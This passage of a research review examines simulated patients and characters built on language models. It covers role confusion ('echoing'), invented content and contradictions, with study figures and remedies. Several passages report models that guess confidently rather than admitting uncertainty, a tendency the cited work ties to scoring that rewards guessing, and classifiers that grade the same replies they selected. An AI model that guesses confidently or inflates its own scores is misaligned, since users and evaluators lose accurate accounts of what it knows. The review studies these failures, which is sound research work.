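A separate problem is that Kane and colleagues describe the VOICE transcripts used for fine-tuning as conversations with standardized patients, whereas VOICE was mainly a study of real patients. *Values and options in cancer care (VOICE)* (Hoerger, Epstein and colleagues, 2013) describes a randomized trial in which some oncologists received communication training and some patients received coaching before a recorded visit. Ali and colleagues, from the same Rochester group, analysed transcripts of 382 of these visits. All the patients had advanced cancer, and many brought a relative or had a nurse or second doctor in the room.

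Standardized patients appeared only in the oncologists' training. Two instructors visited each oncologist twice, playing a 60-year-old man with incurable colon cancer and his wife. They also gave the oncologist feedback on communication and let the oncologist rehearse whatever had gone badly. If half of the roughly 40 oncologists had two sessions each, there were about 40 recordings.

Kane and colleagues do not specify which recordings they used, and the explanation for the role confusion depends on this. If they used the training sessions, the person playing the patient sometimes stepped out of the role to discuss how a doctor should phrase things. A network trained on those turns could have learned the doctor's lines from the data. If they used the real visits, the network learned from hundreds of people with different tumours, treatments and families, and nothing in the training specified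 which patient it should play. That would make inconsistent details likely, even if the network never confused the patient with the doctor. In either case, the end-to-end design would not be the only cause, since cleaner data or a description of the character might have reduced the problem.

### Separating the schema from the wording

Kane and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the result attests to the advantages of a schema-guided approach. Their discussion gives a narrower explanation, that designers could write for one character. The evidence better fits this explanation, because SOPHIE and the network differed both in what chose the next move and in who wrote the words. The table shows the role ratings for the combinations they tested.

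| | People wrote the words | A network writes the words |
|---|---|---|
| A schema and rules choose the move | SOPHIE: 3.78 | Not tested |
| A network chooses the move | Not tested | DialoGPT: 3.30 |

Take the lower left cell, in which a network picks from SOPHIE's written lines without any schema, and call its role rating r. The observed difference then splits into two parts:

$$3.78 - 3.30 = (3.78 - r) + (r - 3.30)$$

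The first bracket is the effect of the schema and its rules when the wording stays the same, and the second is the effect of the written lines when a network does the choosing. If r were 3.78, the schema would have added nothing to the role rating, and if r were 3.30, the schema would account for the whole difference.

The actual value is unknown. But a system that can only choose from a fixed set of patient lines can't confuse roles, however it chooses. Any part of the 0.48 that came from role confusion should therefore be credited to the written lines. The schema could still matter for understanding and emotion, which depend on choosing the right line and not just any line that fits a patient.

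*Flexible Dialogue Management for Virtual Conversational Agents Using Semantically Rich Event Schemas* (Kane, 2023) presented an early form of the hybrid SOPHIE, in which OpenAI's InstructGPT reworded the schema's sentence using background knowledge and a few sample paraphrases. In one example, the doctor asks where the pain is and the schema supplies "My pain is located in my chest." The patient replies that it is mostly in her chest but has been spreading, and that she is really worried about it. This sounds much more like a person, but the spreading pain is a symptom that was not in the schema's sentence. A reader would have to check the background knowledge to find out whether the model had made it up.

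Running both missing versions on the same 308 turns would show how much of SOPHIE's lead depends on the schema. The scores would be easier to interpret if the comparison also included a network that receives the whole conversation and a full description of the patient, since that is how a developer would now build a simulated patient. Replies from human standardized patients would also help, because without them we can't tell whether 3.78 is close to what a trained actor would score or far below it.

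### The journal version

The study later appeared in a journal as Kane, Giugno and colleagues (2024), *Managing Emotional Dialogue for a Virtual Cancer Patient*. The abstract describes the same crowdsourced comparison with a network fine-tuned on standardized-patient dialogues, and mentions no new baseline or experiment. Unlike the 2022 abstract, it qualifies the advantages of a schema-guided approach with "in this domain" and reports that raters saw little deep understanding in SOPHIE's replies. Kane and colleagues recommend combining their framework with more robust language understanding and commonsense reasoning.

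The Rochester group has since used generative AI for the patient's side of the conversation. Haut, Hasan and colleagues tested that version of SOPHIE in a randomized trial, reported in *The Effects of Generative AI Virtual Patient in Serious Illness Communication Skills* (2026).

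## Controlled measurements of role confusion

Shuster and colleagues counted how often a fine-tuned dialogue model took on the wrong identity. It did so in about one reply in 16, affecting a third of its conversations. A year later, Kane and colleagues reported that their own fine-tuned network sometimes talked like the doctor, but they did not count how often. Researchers have since found the same error in much more capable chat models, at rates that vary widely with the model and the setting.

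### How often a fine-tuned model lost its character

Shuster and colleagues used BlenderBot, a model with 2.7 billion parameters trained on 1.5 billion examples of Reddit text. They fine-tuned it on LIGHT, about 8,500 conversations in which people play characters in a fantasy game. Unlike Kane and colleagues' patient, BlenderBot received a description of its character, along with both characters' names and the location. People then held about 100 conversations with each version of the model and marked the faults in every reply. In one typical failure, the model played a kitchen helper asking a hunter for meat. When the hunter named a price, the model replied that it was just a poor hunter trying to make a living.

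The basic version got its identity wrong in 6.45% of replies, and at least once in 35.1% of conversations. People playing the same kind of character did so in 1.34% of replies and 5% of conversations.

A small rate per reply adds up over a conversation. If each reply goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in n replies is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

The published percentages are consistent with 775 replies in 97 conversations, or about eight replies each. With p = 0.0645 and n = 8, the formula gives a 41% chance that a conversation contains at least one mistaken reply. The measured share was a little lower, at 35.1%, because the errors clustered, with about 50 mistaken replies in 34 conversations. SOPHIE's pilot conversations averaged about 13 turns, so the same error rate would affect up to 58% of them. An error rate that seems tolerable for single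 replies can therefore be too high for a training patient.

### What reduced the error and what did not

Several of the remedies that Shuster and colleagues tried depend on a speaker classifier, a second network that predicts which character said a line, given its context. The best version was correct 89% of the time when choosing among 427 characters. Another version works on unfinished sentences. In a scene between a mermaid and a sea witch, the words "Hey there" give almost no information about who is speaking, but if the next word is "Mermaid!", the classifier assigns a probability of 0.998 to the sea witch.

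The table shows the main results. "Short" and "long" refer to context windows of 128 and 1,024 tokens.

| Version | What changes | Replies with mistaken identity | Conversations with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model, short | Nothing | 6.45% | 35.1% |
| Basic model, long | The whole conversation and description fit in the window | 7.35% | 38.4% |
| Re-ranking, short | The model drafts several replies and the classifier picks one | 5.56% | 34.7% |
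| Re-ranking during writing, short | The classifier also scores candidate words at some points in the sentence | 4.27% | 33.7% |
| Unlikelihood training, short | Training lowers the probability of words that suggest the wrong speaker | 10.51% | 43.0% |
| Multi-objective training, long | The model also learns to name the speaker | 10.00% | 49.0% |
| Repeated attention to the profile, long | The model goes over its character description again before each word | 4.00% | 23.8% |
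| Repeated attention plus re-ranking, short | Both of these | 2.23% | 14.7% |
| People | | 1.34% | 5% |

Re-ranking alone did little because the drafts were often nearly identical, so the classifier had no good one to choose. Drafting more varied replies made the results worse. The classifier then rated 97% of the chosen replies as in character, but people found mistaken identity in 8.7% of them. The classifier's score was no longer a fair measure because it had selected the replies it was rating. The same problem can arise whenever a developer uses one model both to filter and to evaluate a virtual patient's replies.

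Both changes to the training objective failed. Shuster and colleagues suspect that unlikelihood training did not work because too many other words lead to the same mistake. The failure of multi-objective training is more surprising, because that model could identify the right speaker among 427 characters 87% of the time, yet it confused identities more often than the basic version. A model can evidently encode who is speaking without using that information to choose its words. The internal record of the speaker that Li and colleagues found in some newer models therefore does not guarantee that those models stay in role.

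A longer context window showed no sign of reducing identity errors. The long version made about 58, against 50 for the short one, a difference small enough to be chance. The longer window should have helped if the model was just losing its description. The description drops out of the short window as the conversation grows, whereas everything fits in the long one.

A likely explanation is that the model gives too little attention to information already in its input. Attention is the set of weights that determine how much a network draws on each earlier token. In an example that Shuster and colleagues plotted, the basic model spread its attention over the whole text and gave almost none to the characters' names. The successful remedy adds a step in which the network attends again to only the profile and setting, using the same parameters as before. This raised the long version's classifier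 score from about 88% to 92%. Attending again to the entire input, including the conversation, left the score unchanged.

Later work has had more success with training. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training a simulated user with a reward for each utterance that a judge model finds consistent with the user's assigned persona or earlier lines. This reduced inconsistency compared with both ordinary fine-tuning and prompting. The reward applies to a whole utterance in the context of its conversation, whereas unlikelihood training penalized individual words. However, the reward measures consistency in general and does not separately identify replies that belong to the other party.

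### Echoing between prompted assistants

BlenderBot predates ChatGPT, and current chat models follow instructions far better. Shekkizhar and colleagues tested whether an instruction such as "you are the customer" is enough to keep these newer models in their roles. They had pairs of language-model agents negotiate a hotel booking, a car sale or a supply contract. They combined 22 customer models with three seller models, for a total of 66 configurations, and ran more than 2,500 conversations. They use the term "echoing" for the failure in which one agent takes on the identity of the other.

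In one hotel conversation, the hotel agent confirmed a reservation for a Mr. Smith. The customer agent, which was supposed to represent Mr. Smith, then confirmed the same reservation back to the hotel and said it looked forward to welcoming him.

Echoing occurred in roughly 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the setting. Across the three sales settings, the rate was 64% to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2% to 10% for GPT-5. GPT-4o ranged from 17% in supply contracts to 58% in car sales. Increasing the reasoning effort before each reply made almost no difference, with an average rate of 32.7% at low effort and 32.9% at high effort. Models that did not reason averaged 37.7%.

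These rates cover only the 93% of conversations that ended in a deal, so a developer who checked only whether the booking went through would have missed the problem.

The rates also depend on which model judges the conversations. GPT-4o judged whether an agent had switched roles in each conversation. On 150 conversations, it agreed with human reviewers 91% of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.82). But when Shekkizhar and colleagues gave one sample of conversations to four judge models, the share flagged ranged from 28% for GPT-4o to 46% for GPT-4.1. The ranking of the tested models is probably more reliable than any single percentage.

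On average, echoing began at turn 7.6. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the instructions lose influence as the conversation grows. Echoing might also start late because that is when deals close. Most conversations ended within ten turns, and in several of the published examples the customer starts echoing while confirming the booking, just after the seller has used the same phrases. Telling these explanations apart would require conversations that continue well after an early deal.

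The setting closest to SOPHIE was a medical check-up, with one agent as the doctor and the other as the patient. Most models showed no echoing. The exceptions were GPT-5 (2%), the Gemini 2.5 models (15% to 18%) and the small Llama 3.1 8B (30%). In one example, the patient, played by Gemini 2.5 Flash, began to interpret its own blood-sugar readings and told the doctor, "your diabetes might not be as well-controlled as we'd like."

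Shekkizhar and colleagues think the clear difference in authority between doctor and patient may protect against echoing. The judge may also have missed cases, since a well-informed patient can sound somewhat like a doctor without changing roles. The human reviewers checked only the three sales settings, so the medical figures are less certain than the rest.

#### Instructions and a field for the role

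Stronger instructions helped only a little. The most explicit version stated that the customer agent represented only the customer's interests and was not responsible for the hotel's success. With this instruction, Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed in about two thirds of conversations.

A more effective remedy was to make each agent fill in two fields every turn, one for its role and one for its message. The program passed only the message to the other agent. Echoing fell to about 9%, but this figure is not comparable to the 70% above because the trial covered only GPT and Sonnet models, not Gemini. Some of those GPT models already had rates below 10% without the remedy.

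The two fields amount to a very small schema for the model's output. Code can check that the role field contains "customer", but it cannot ensure that the message sounds like a customer. The remaining 9% is a measure of how much can still go wrong when a model follows the required format but writes the message itself.

A reminder in the wrong place can do harm. In a separate attempt, the program added the identity reminder to the end of the agent's own previous message every few turns. The agents began to copy the reminder into their replies, and one customer agent that was already speaking as the hotel continued to do so even with "You are a customer agent" written below its message.

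### Speaker labels as an explanation

Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, offer a simpler explanation for some of these errors: the program may label the conversation from the wrong point of view. Suppose two chat models play Ellen and her doctor, and the program keeps one shared transcript that labels the doctor's lines "assistant" and Ellen's "user". Chat models learn to treat text labelled "assistant" as their own, so when a model has to write Ellen's next line, the doctor's lines look like its own earlier lines.

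The remedy is to store who said what under neutral names and relabel the history for each speaker. For agent i and a line spoken by s, the label is

$$\phi_i(s) = \begin{cases} \text{SELF} & \text{if } s = i \\ \text{PARTNER} & \text{if } s \neq i \end{cases}$$

Ellen's question is then labeled SELF when the program requests Ellen's next line and PARTNER when it requests the doctor's. The words and their order stay the same.

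Luo and Laban tested this on conversations between a client with a problem and a responder, using GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus in all nine pairings. With the ordinary history, human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations, depending on the pairing, and the rate was highest when GPT-4o-mini played both roles. In a published example from one of these conversations, a client who felt overwhelmed by financial planning asked the responder, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" With the relabelled history, the annotators found no echoing in any pairing.

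A judge model still flagged 3% to 24% of the relabelled conversations for echoing. Its earlier performance suggests many of these were false alarms. On a sample with the ordinary history, Luo and Laban report 86% agreement with people, 97% precision (the share of flagged conversations that contained echoing) and 86% recall (the share of echoing conversations that the judge flagged). These figures imply that the judge wrongly flagged about 15% of the conversations without echoing, though the sample contained very few such conversations.

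The zero is still less certain than it looks. Luo and Laban write in one place that people read every relabelled conversation, and in another that people checked only those the judge had flagged. If the second description is right, the check could have missed cases the judge didn't flag. The two annotators agreed on 92% of a shared sample, with a kappa of 0.72, so some of their judgements may also be wrong.

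Wrong labels cannot be the whole cause. The code that Shekkizhar and colleagues published for their failed reminder searches for an agent's own last message under the label "assistant", which suggests that the turns were already labelled correctly for each agent, yet the agents still echoed. Relabelling is easy, and any developer of a simulated patient should do it, but it will help little if the program already labels the turns correctly.

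Luo and Laban name two other possible causes. The first is a feedback loop in which each agent adapts to the other's slips. In the budget conversation, the client later offered to be there for the responder, and the responder thanked the client for the support, so the two had switched roles. The second is that developers train chat models to be helpful assistants, which may make them poor at playing anyone who needs help.

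### The effect of assistant training

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, tested the second explanation with a scripted exchange too short for a feedback loop to develop. A user asks a question with multiple-choice options, such as the nickname of the monster that the beauty loved. The assistant replies that it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. The model under test then writes the user's next turn. A real user who wanted to know the answer could not supply it, so a model that offers one has taken on the assistant's role.

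Across 2,000 such exchanges, four chat models instructed to play the user stayed in role 39% to 80% of the time. The larger models stayed in role less often. GPT-4o did so 39% of the time, compared with 80% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and the Llama models showed the same pattern.

Naous and colleagues also trained their own models on the users' side of about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. They started from base models, which have been trained only to predict text, not to act as assistants. The resulting user models stayed in role 91% to 94% of the time, and an earlier model of the same kind reached 98%. Models trained from a chat model instead matched real users' writing less closely.

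This result matters for Kane and colleagues' explanation because their patient model was trained in much the same way, as a text predictor fine-tuned on one party's turns. Fine-tuning on transcripts does not by itself make a model confuse its role, and in this test it protected against role confusion far better than prompting a chat model did. But the patient model was more than 20 times smaller than the largest user model, and it had no speaker labels and little context. Any of these could explain why it confused its role.

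Newer models still show traces of the assistant when they play someone else. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for the cause inside Qwen 3.5 9B. They had the model reflect on the same conversation once as the user and once as the assistant, then subtracted its average internal activity in one role from that in the other. The result is a direction inside the network that represents the user's role. Strengthening it made the model write shorter, more casual requests. Most of the assistant-like traits they examined, such as being cooperative and accommodating, pointed in the opposite direction.

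In conversations of 20 to 40 messages, this user signal weakened over time, whichever of four descriptions the model had received. This is consistent with echoing starting late in a conversation, although Jeong and colleagues measured how much the model resembled a user and did not count outright role changes.

They also compared simulated students in mathematics tutoring with real ones. Without a detailed profile, the Qwen model asked a clarifying question in 75% of its messages, while real students did so in 37%. It showed a misunderstanding in 4%, compared with 22% for real students. A simulated patient with the same habits would pass any simple test of staying in role, but it would be far too easy to talk to. Strengthening the user signal did not solve this. At the highest setting, the model expressed doubt much more often than real students did and lost some of the individual traits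 in its profile.

On a five-point scale of similarity to the real students, GPT 5.4 scored 2.75 with basic instructions and 3.59 with a full profile, hints about message length and a request to reason first. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 3.05 to 3.73. A detailed description of the person clearly helps current models, but they still fall short of full similarity to the students. Researchers are still looking for better reminders, and *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) compares their timing and content in models including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5.

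### Are role confusion and invention one failure?

Kane and colleagues treat role confusion and invented content as related. If they were the same failure, a remedy for one should also reduce the other. The full ratings from Shuster and colleagues let us partly test this, because people marked contradictions and mistaken identity separately.

Across the 19 rated systems, the rates of identity confusion and self-contradiction had a correlation of 0.67, but individual remedies often affected only one of them.

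| Remedy | Mistaken identity, before and after | Contradiction, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attention to the profile, long | 7.35% → 4.00% | 7.48% → 4.13% |
| Repeated attention plus re-ranking, short | 6.45% → 2.23% | 8.26% → 5.33% |
| Re-ranking during writing, short | 6.45% → 4.27% | 8.26% → 8.28% |
| Repeated attention to words chosen by the classifier, long | 7.35% → 5.51% | 7.48% → 10.17% |

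The profile contains both the character's name and the facts about it, which plausibly explains why a model that gives the profile more weight improves on both. The speaker classifier only penalizes lines that fit the wrong character, so it would miss the contradiction if a mermaid said she loves the shore and later said she hates it, because both lines fit a mermaid. The rise to 10.17% in the last row could be partly chance, but it is not an improvement.

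The correlation also doesn't come from people marking the same reply with two faults. For the basic short-context model, 24.0% of replies had at least one fault, and the rates of the five kinds of fault add up to 25.7%, so few replies can have had more than one.

LIGHT is poorly suited to studying invented content because players are supposed to make up details about their characters. Naous and colleagues provide better evidence from conversations in which a simulated user had to get help with a programming or mathematics problem. Their trained user model, which had kept its role in 94% of the earlier tests, added demands that were not in its instructions at a rate of 43.8%. GPT-4o, which had kept its role in only 39% of those tests, did so at a rate of 1.1%. The additions included sample test cases and function names.

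In this comparison, the model that was better at staying in role was also much more likely to make things up. That may be desirable in a simulated customer, because real users also add requirements as they go, but a simulated patient might invent a sister who isn't in the file. The model may do this because it was trained to write users' full messages from brief summaries that left out the details, and so learned to supply its own.

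The echoing transcripts show that the two failures can also occur together or separately. When a seller had no details on a certain battery, the customer agent, OpenAI's o3, wrote the sales proposal itself and offered 100,000 cells at $3.20 each. It therefore took the seller's role and invented a price. The patient that interpreted its blood-sugar readings took the doctor's role, but the readings may well have been accurate.

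Role confusion and invented content are therefore better treated as separate failures, though in some models both occur because the description has too little influence on the reply. A designer cannot infer one from a measurement of the other.

### From paired assistants to a patient and a learner

None of these experiments matches a fine-tuned patient talking with a medical student. The table shows where each one differs.

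| Study | Model under test | Conversation partner | Role errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kane and colleagues | Small network fine-tuned on patients' turns | Recorded turns of people talking with SOPHIE | Not counted |
| Shuster and colleagues | Larger network fine-tuned on role play | A person | 35% of conversations |
| Shekkizhar and colleagues, medical setting | Chat models with instructions | Another chat model | 0% to 30% of conversations |
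| Luo and Laban, ordinary history | Chat models with instructions | Another chat model | 9% to 82% of conversations |
| Naous and colleagues | Networks fine-tuned on users' turns | One scripted reply | 2% to 9% of replies |

The BlenderBot experiment is the closest match to Kane and colleagues' patient, since it also involved a fine-tuned model from before the chat era and a human partner. Its rate of 6.45% per reply is a reasonable guess at the order of magnitude of the patient's rate. The patient's true rate could be higher, because its network was smaller and had no description of its character, or lower, because it learned from the turns of one kind of speaker, whereas BlenderBot had to play hundreds of different characters.

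The echoing rates are weak evidence about the DialoGPT patient. DialoGPT was not trained as an assistant, so it had no assistant habits to revert to. Its mistakes on one test item also did not carry over to the next, so no feedback loop could form. The problem of telling speakers apart does apply to DialoGPT, and is worse because the model received no speaker labels.

If a developer builds a simulated patient today by prompting a chat model, the echoing results matter much more. Shekkizhar and colleagues expect a human partner to steady the conversation, but they did not test this. A medical student will indeed keep talking like a doctor even if the patient slips out of role, yet BlenderBot confused its identity in a third of its conversations with people. Role confusion was also the most common failure of the hybrid SOPHIE, which used GPT-3.5. A learner who is unsure of the right words may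 not recognize the slip as an error, or may just answer the patient's question.

Designers of recent simulated patients build in checks for role confusion. In *ResidencyRL* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash plays patients from a full medical record and checks each draft reply for eleven kinds of failure, including knowing more than the patient plausibly would and being too cooperative. The knowledge check should catch a patient who interprets laboratory results for the doctor. By itself, it would not catch Ellen asking how much the doctor would like to know about the prognosis, because that question requires no medical knowledge.

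## Controlled measurements of invented and contradictory content

A dialogue model can learn to make things up from its training conversations, even if nobody in them was lying. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) checked three conversation datasets that researchers commonly used to train models to talk about a supplied text. In all three, more than 60% of the human-written replies contained something the text did not support. Other researchers have traced invented content to fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts and to scoring that rewards guesses.

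### Unsupported replies in the training data

In each collection, pairs of people chatted about a topic with a relevant passage to draw on. Wizard of Wikipedia covers general topics, CMU-DoG covers films, and TopicalChat draws on news and Reddit as well as Wikipedia. Two linguists judged 200 replies from each, with high agreement (Fleiss' kappa of 0.83 to 0.89). They called a reply a full hallucination if it contained anything the passage did not support, or a partial one if it also contained supported information. They classed the remaining replies as generic ("Sounds good"), faithful to the passage, or "uncooperative", which means faithful but a poor response to the other person.

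In one annotated example, a passage defines cinematography as the science or art of motion-picture photography, and the other speaker asks what the model thinks of it.

- GPT-2 replied that it was in school for the subject and had practised photography for over 15 years. None of this is in the passage, so the reply is a full hallucination.
- DoHA, a model with separate attention for the passage and the conversation, replied that it enjoyed the science and art of motion-picture photography. The description comes from the passage but the enjoyment does not, so this is a partial hallucination.
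- CTRL, a version of GPT-2 with extra input codes that steer it towards supported statements, said "You're right" and recited the definition. This counts as faithful, although the other speaker had made no claim to agree with.

The table shows the share of replies with any unsupported content. Each model was fine-tuned on the collection in question and received the passage with every conversation.

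| Collection | People | GPT-2 | DoHA | CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 62.0% | 81.2% | 68.5% | 36.0% |
| CMU-DoG | 66.5% | 81.5% | 72.5% | 67.0% |
| TopicalChat | 63.9% | 79.0% | 78.0% | 65.2% |

GPT-2 exceeded the human rate by 15 to 19 percentage points. The gap was wider for fully unsupported replies in Wizard of Wikipedia, which made up 66.0% of GPT-2's replies and 19.7% of people's. People more often mixed supported and unsupported statements. Dziri and colleagues conclude that models amplify the hallucinations in their training data. With only 200 replies per model and collection, the evidence supports this conclusion well for GPT-2 but not for the other models. DoHA's increases of about 6 points on the first two collections could be chance, and CTRL showed no clear increase on any collection. CTRL's low rate on Wizard of Wikipedia came with more uncooperative replies,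 at 42.0% compared with 8.5% for people.

Dziri and colleagues counted opinions, feelings and true facts from outside the passage as hallucinations, so none of these figures is a rate of false statements. Opinions and feelings made up more than half of the hallucinations in the human responses in each collection. If Ellen said that she was frightened and her file didn't mention it, this test would count her reply as a hallucination.

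The result is still relevant to Kane and colleagues' network, which had no patient file during training. When a patient mentioned radiation treatment that had not come up earlier in the network's context, fine-tuning trained the network to state such details without a source in its input.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Some researchers suspected that fine-tuning a model on facts it does not know teaches it to answer questions even when it does not know the answer. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, 2024) tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S with short questions about people and places. They sampled 170 answers to each question and called a fact unknown if none of them was correct. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on training sets of the same size but with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the copies on other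 questions.

The copies learned unknown facts far more slowly than known ones, and their accuracy fell as they did so. Across all the runs, accuracy in per cent was close to

$$36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

where k is the share of the fine-tuning set that consists of known facts the copy has learned, and u is the same for unknown facts. The copy trained only on unknown facts answered 37.5% of the test questions correctly when Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at its best point, but 25.8% after 50 passes through the data. It lost much that the original model had known well. On questions that the original model had reliably answered correctly, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

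Stopping early and removing the unknown facts each avoided most of the damage. A third remedy was to replace the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know". In a set where half the facts were unknown, the copy trained without this change answered every test question and got 43.0% right. With the change, it answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from 57 to about 22, and right answers from 43 to about 36.

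Kane and colleagues made five passes through their transcripts. Gekhman and colleagues' early stopping point came after 5 to 10 passes, when the copies had learned few of the unknown facts. This mechanism may therefore have done little harm to the patient network, although the models and data are too different for a close comparison. Gekhman and colleagues also tested only one model, but *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites later studies with similar results. In one, newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts.

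### Why guessing pays

Even a model trained only on true statements will make some up, according to Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that generating true statements is at least as hard as recognizing them, and use birthdays as an example. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones. A language model becomes a test of truth if we accept every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability, namely one divided by the number of plausible false statements. Suppose we apply this test to a mixture of half true and half randomly chosen false statements, and it is wrong at a rate e. The share of errors in what the model generates is then at least

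$$2e - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at that threshold. Both corrections are usually small. False birthdays vastly outnumber true ones, and training on text prediction pushes δ towards zero, because a miscalibrated model could improve its predictions by rescaling its probabilities. If the test is wrong 10% of the time, at least about 20% of the birthdays that the model generates will be false.

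The test cannot do well on birthdays missing from the training text, because other people's birthdays provide no clue. Kalai and colleagues derive a rule of thumb from this. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text occur exactly once, a model that has only learned to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Ellen's family is an arbitrary fact of the same kind. If a third of the patients in the transcripts mention a sister when a doctor asks about relatives, a well-calibrated network without Ellen's file will say Ellen has a sister about a third of the time. It would therefore invent a relative in some conversations even though it predicts transcripts well.

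#### The effect of scoring

After training chat models to predict text, developers train them further, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues think that errors persist because most tests award one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore raises a model's expected score even when the guess has only a 10% chance of being right. They examined ten widely used tests and found that only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty.

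They propose adding a confidence target t to the instructions, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. For a model with probability p of being right, the expected score of an answer is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points, so a model that is 60% sure can expect to lose 3 points by answering and should admit that it doesn't know.

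This proves which answer earns the best score, but not that scoring caused current models to guess. Testing that directly would require training otherwise identical models under the two scoring rules. The *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), again attributes hallucinations to both text prediction and scoring.

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Wrong with Confidence*. They gave five openly available models 142 questions in two forms, one complete and one with the subject removed. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer for 33.7% of the incomplete questions. They answered the rest, usually without mentioning that anything was missing. Their answers were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with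 39.1% for complete questions. Three quarters of all wrong answers contained no expression of doubt.

Kalai and colleagues would expect this behaviour, but it could also have other causes. Sadi and colleagues told the models to answer concisely, which may have discouraged questions, and ran the reasoning models at their lowest effort setting.

#### Whether invention is inevitable

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues, contrary to Kalai and colleagues, that fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee some baseline rate of hallucination, which scoring then increases. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a related proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues offer a simple counterexample, a program that has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else.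 The dispute is largely about whether a refusal counts as a failure. Their program avoids hallucination for the same reason as a virtual patient with a fixed list of replies, and it can likewise answer only a narrow range of questions.

*The System Hallucination Scale* mentions a third cause. Human raters prefer replies that agree with them, so training on their ratings can favour agreement over truth. This could be a problem for a simulated patient if a doctor asks leading questions, such as whether the pain has spread to her back.

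### Contradictions and attempts to prevent them

*Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (Roller et al., 2020) introduced BlenderBot, which Shuster and colleagues later fine-tuned on role play. People found its conversations more engaging than those between humans in 49% of comparisons. But Roller and colleagues warned that it sometimes contradicted itself, forgot what the user had said and invented facts. In one conversation it placed Georgia in the American Midwest. When they asked it about Wojciech Zaremba, an AI researcher born in Poland, it described an Italian footballer.

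BlenderBot's developers gave examples of invented and contradictory content but no error rates, and they thought their evaluation hid these errors. The conversations began with "Hi!", lasted about 14 turns and rarely went beyond hobbies and pets. BlenderBot also tended to change the subject before a topic became difficult. Shuster and colleagues later found contradictions in about 8% of its replies in role play, not counting mistaken identity, which they treated as a separate kind of contradiction.

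#### Detecting a contradiction

Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020), in *I like fish, especially dolphins*, built a detector for such cases. In one of their examples, a chatbot says it is a stay-at-home mom and, asked how many children it has, replies that it has none yet. The detector compares the latest utterance with each of the same speaker's earlier ones and takes the highest score:

$$\max_i f(u_i, u_n)$$

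where f is a network's estimate of the probability that utterance uₙ contradicts the earlier utterance uᵢ. Nie and colleagues trained it on conversations in which people had deliberately contradicted themselves.

They also tried giving the network the whole conversation as one text. This did slightly better than comparing utterances in pairs on conversations like those in training (96.9% correct, compared with 93.2%), but much worse on conversations with chatbots (70.0%, compared with 84.7%). Pairwise comparison is a small piece of explicit structure, and here it improved the detector's results on unfamiliar material.

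Those tests contained equal numbers of contradictory and consistent conversations. In the full chatbot logs, only 381 of 8,933 utterances were contradictions, even though Nie and colleagues had asked some participants to provoke them. The detector caught 74% of the 381, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. It therefore caught about 280 contradictions and raised about 900 false alarms, or roughly one per ten consistent utterances. That false alarm rate is tolerable if an alarm only makes the program draft another reply, but the detector would be a poor basis for grading a virtual patient.

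Nie and colleagues then used the detector to choose among BlenderBot's drafts. Half of the test contexts had originally led to a contradiction. With varied drafts, the share of contradictory replies fell from 31.8% to 25.6% according to human judges, but from 29.0% to 1.1% according to the detector. As with Shuster and colleagues' speaker classifier, the detector's scores were no longer a fair measure of replies it had been used to select.

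#### Training against contradictions

Another approach changes the model itself. *Don't Say That!* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019) applied unlikelihood training to pairs of sentences that crowdworkers had labeled contradictory. Ordinary training raises log p for each recorded token, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token. Unlikelihood training also raises log(1 − p) for each token of a contradictory reply, which makes that reply less probable.

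The starting model preferred a contradiction to a neutral sentence in 82% of pairs. The paper attributes this to shared wording. "I don't have a dog" repeats most of "I have a dog", so a text predictor may find it more probable than a sentence about something else. After the training, the model preferred the contradiction in only 22% of pairs. Its perplexity on contradictions rose from 12.5 to 248.9, while its perplexity on ordinary conversation hardly changed (11.4 to 11.9).

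These effects are large, but they were measured on sentences that the experimenters supplied. Nie and colleagues point out that the experiment did not measure how often the model contradicted itself in its own replies. Shuster and colleagues used unlikelihood training to reduce mistaken identity, but human raters found more of these errors in the resulting conversations.

### Rates in newer models

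BlenderBot's error rates are a poor guide to those of today's chat models. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models from late 2025 on difficult questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model asked two follow-up questions, so each conversation had three turns. The tested model had to cite a source for every factual claim, and a judge model with web access checked the citations. A claim failed if the source did not exist or did not support it. For programming, the judge assessed each reply as a whole, looking for invented packages and functions.

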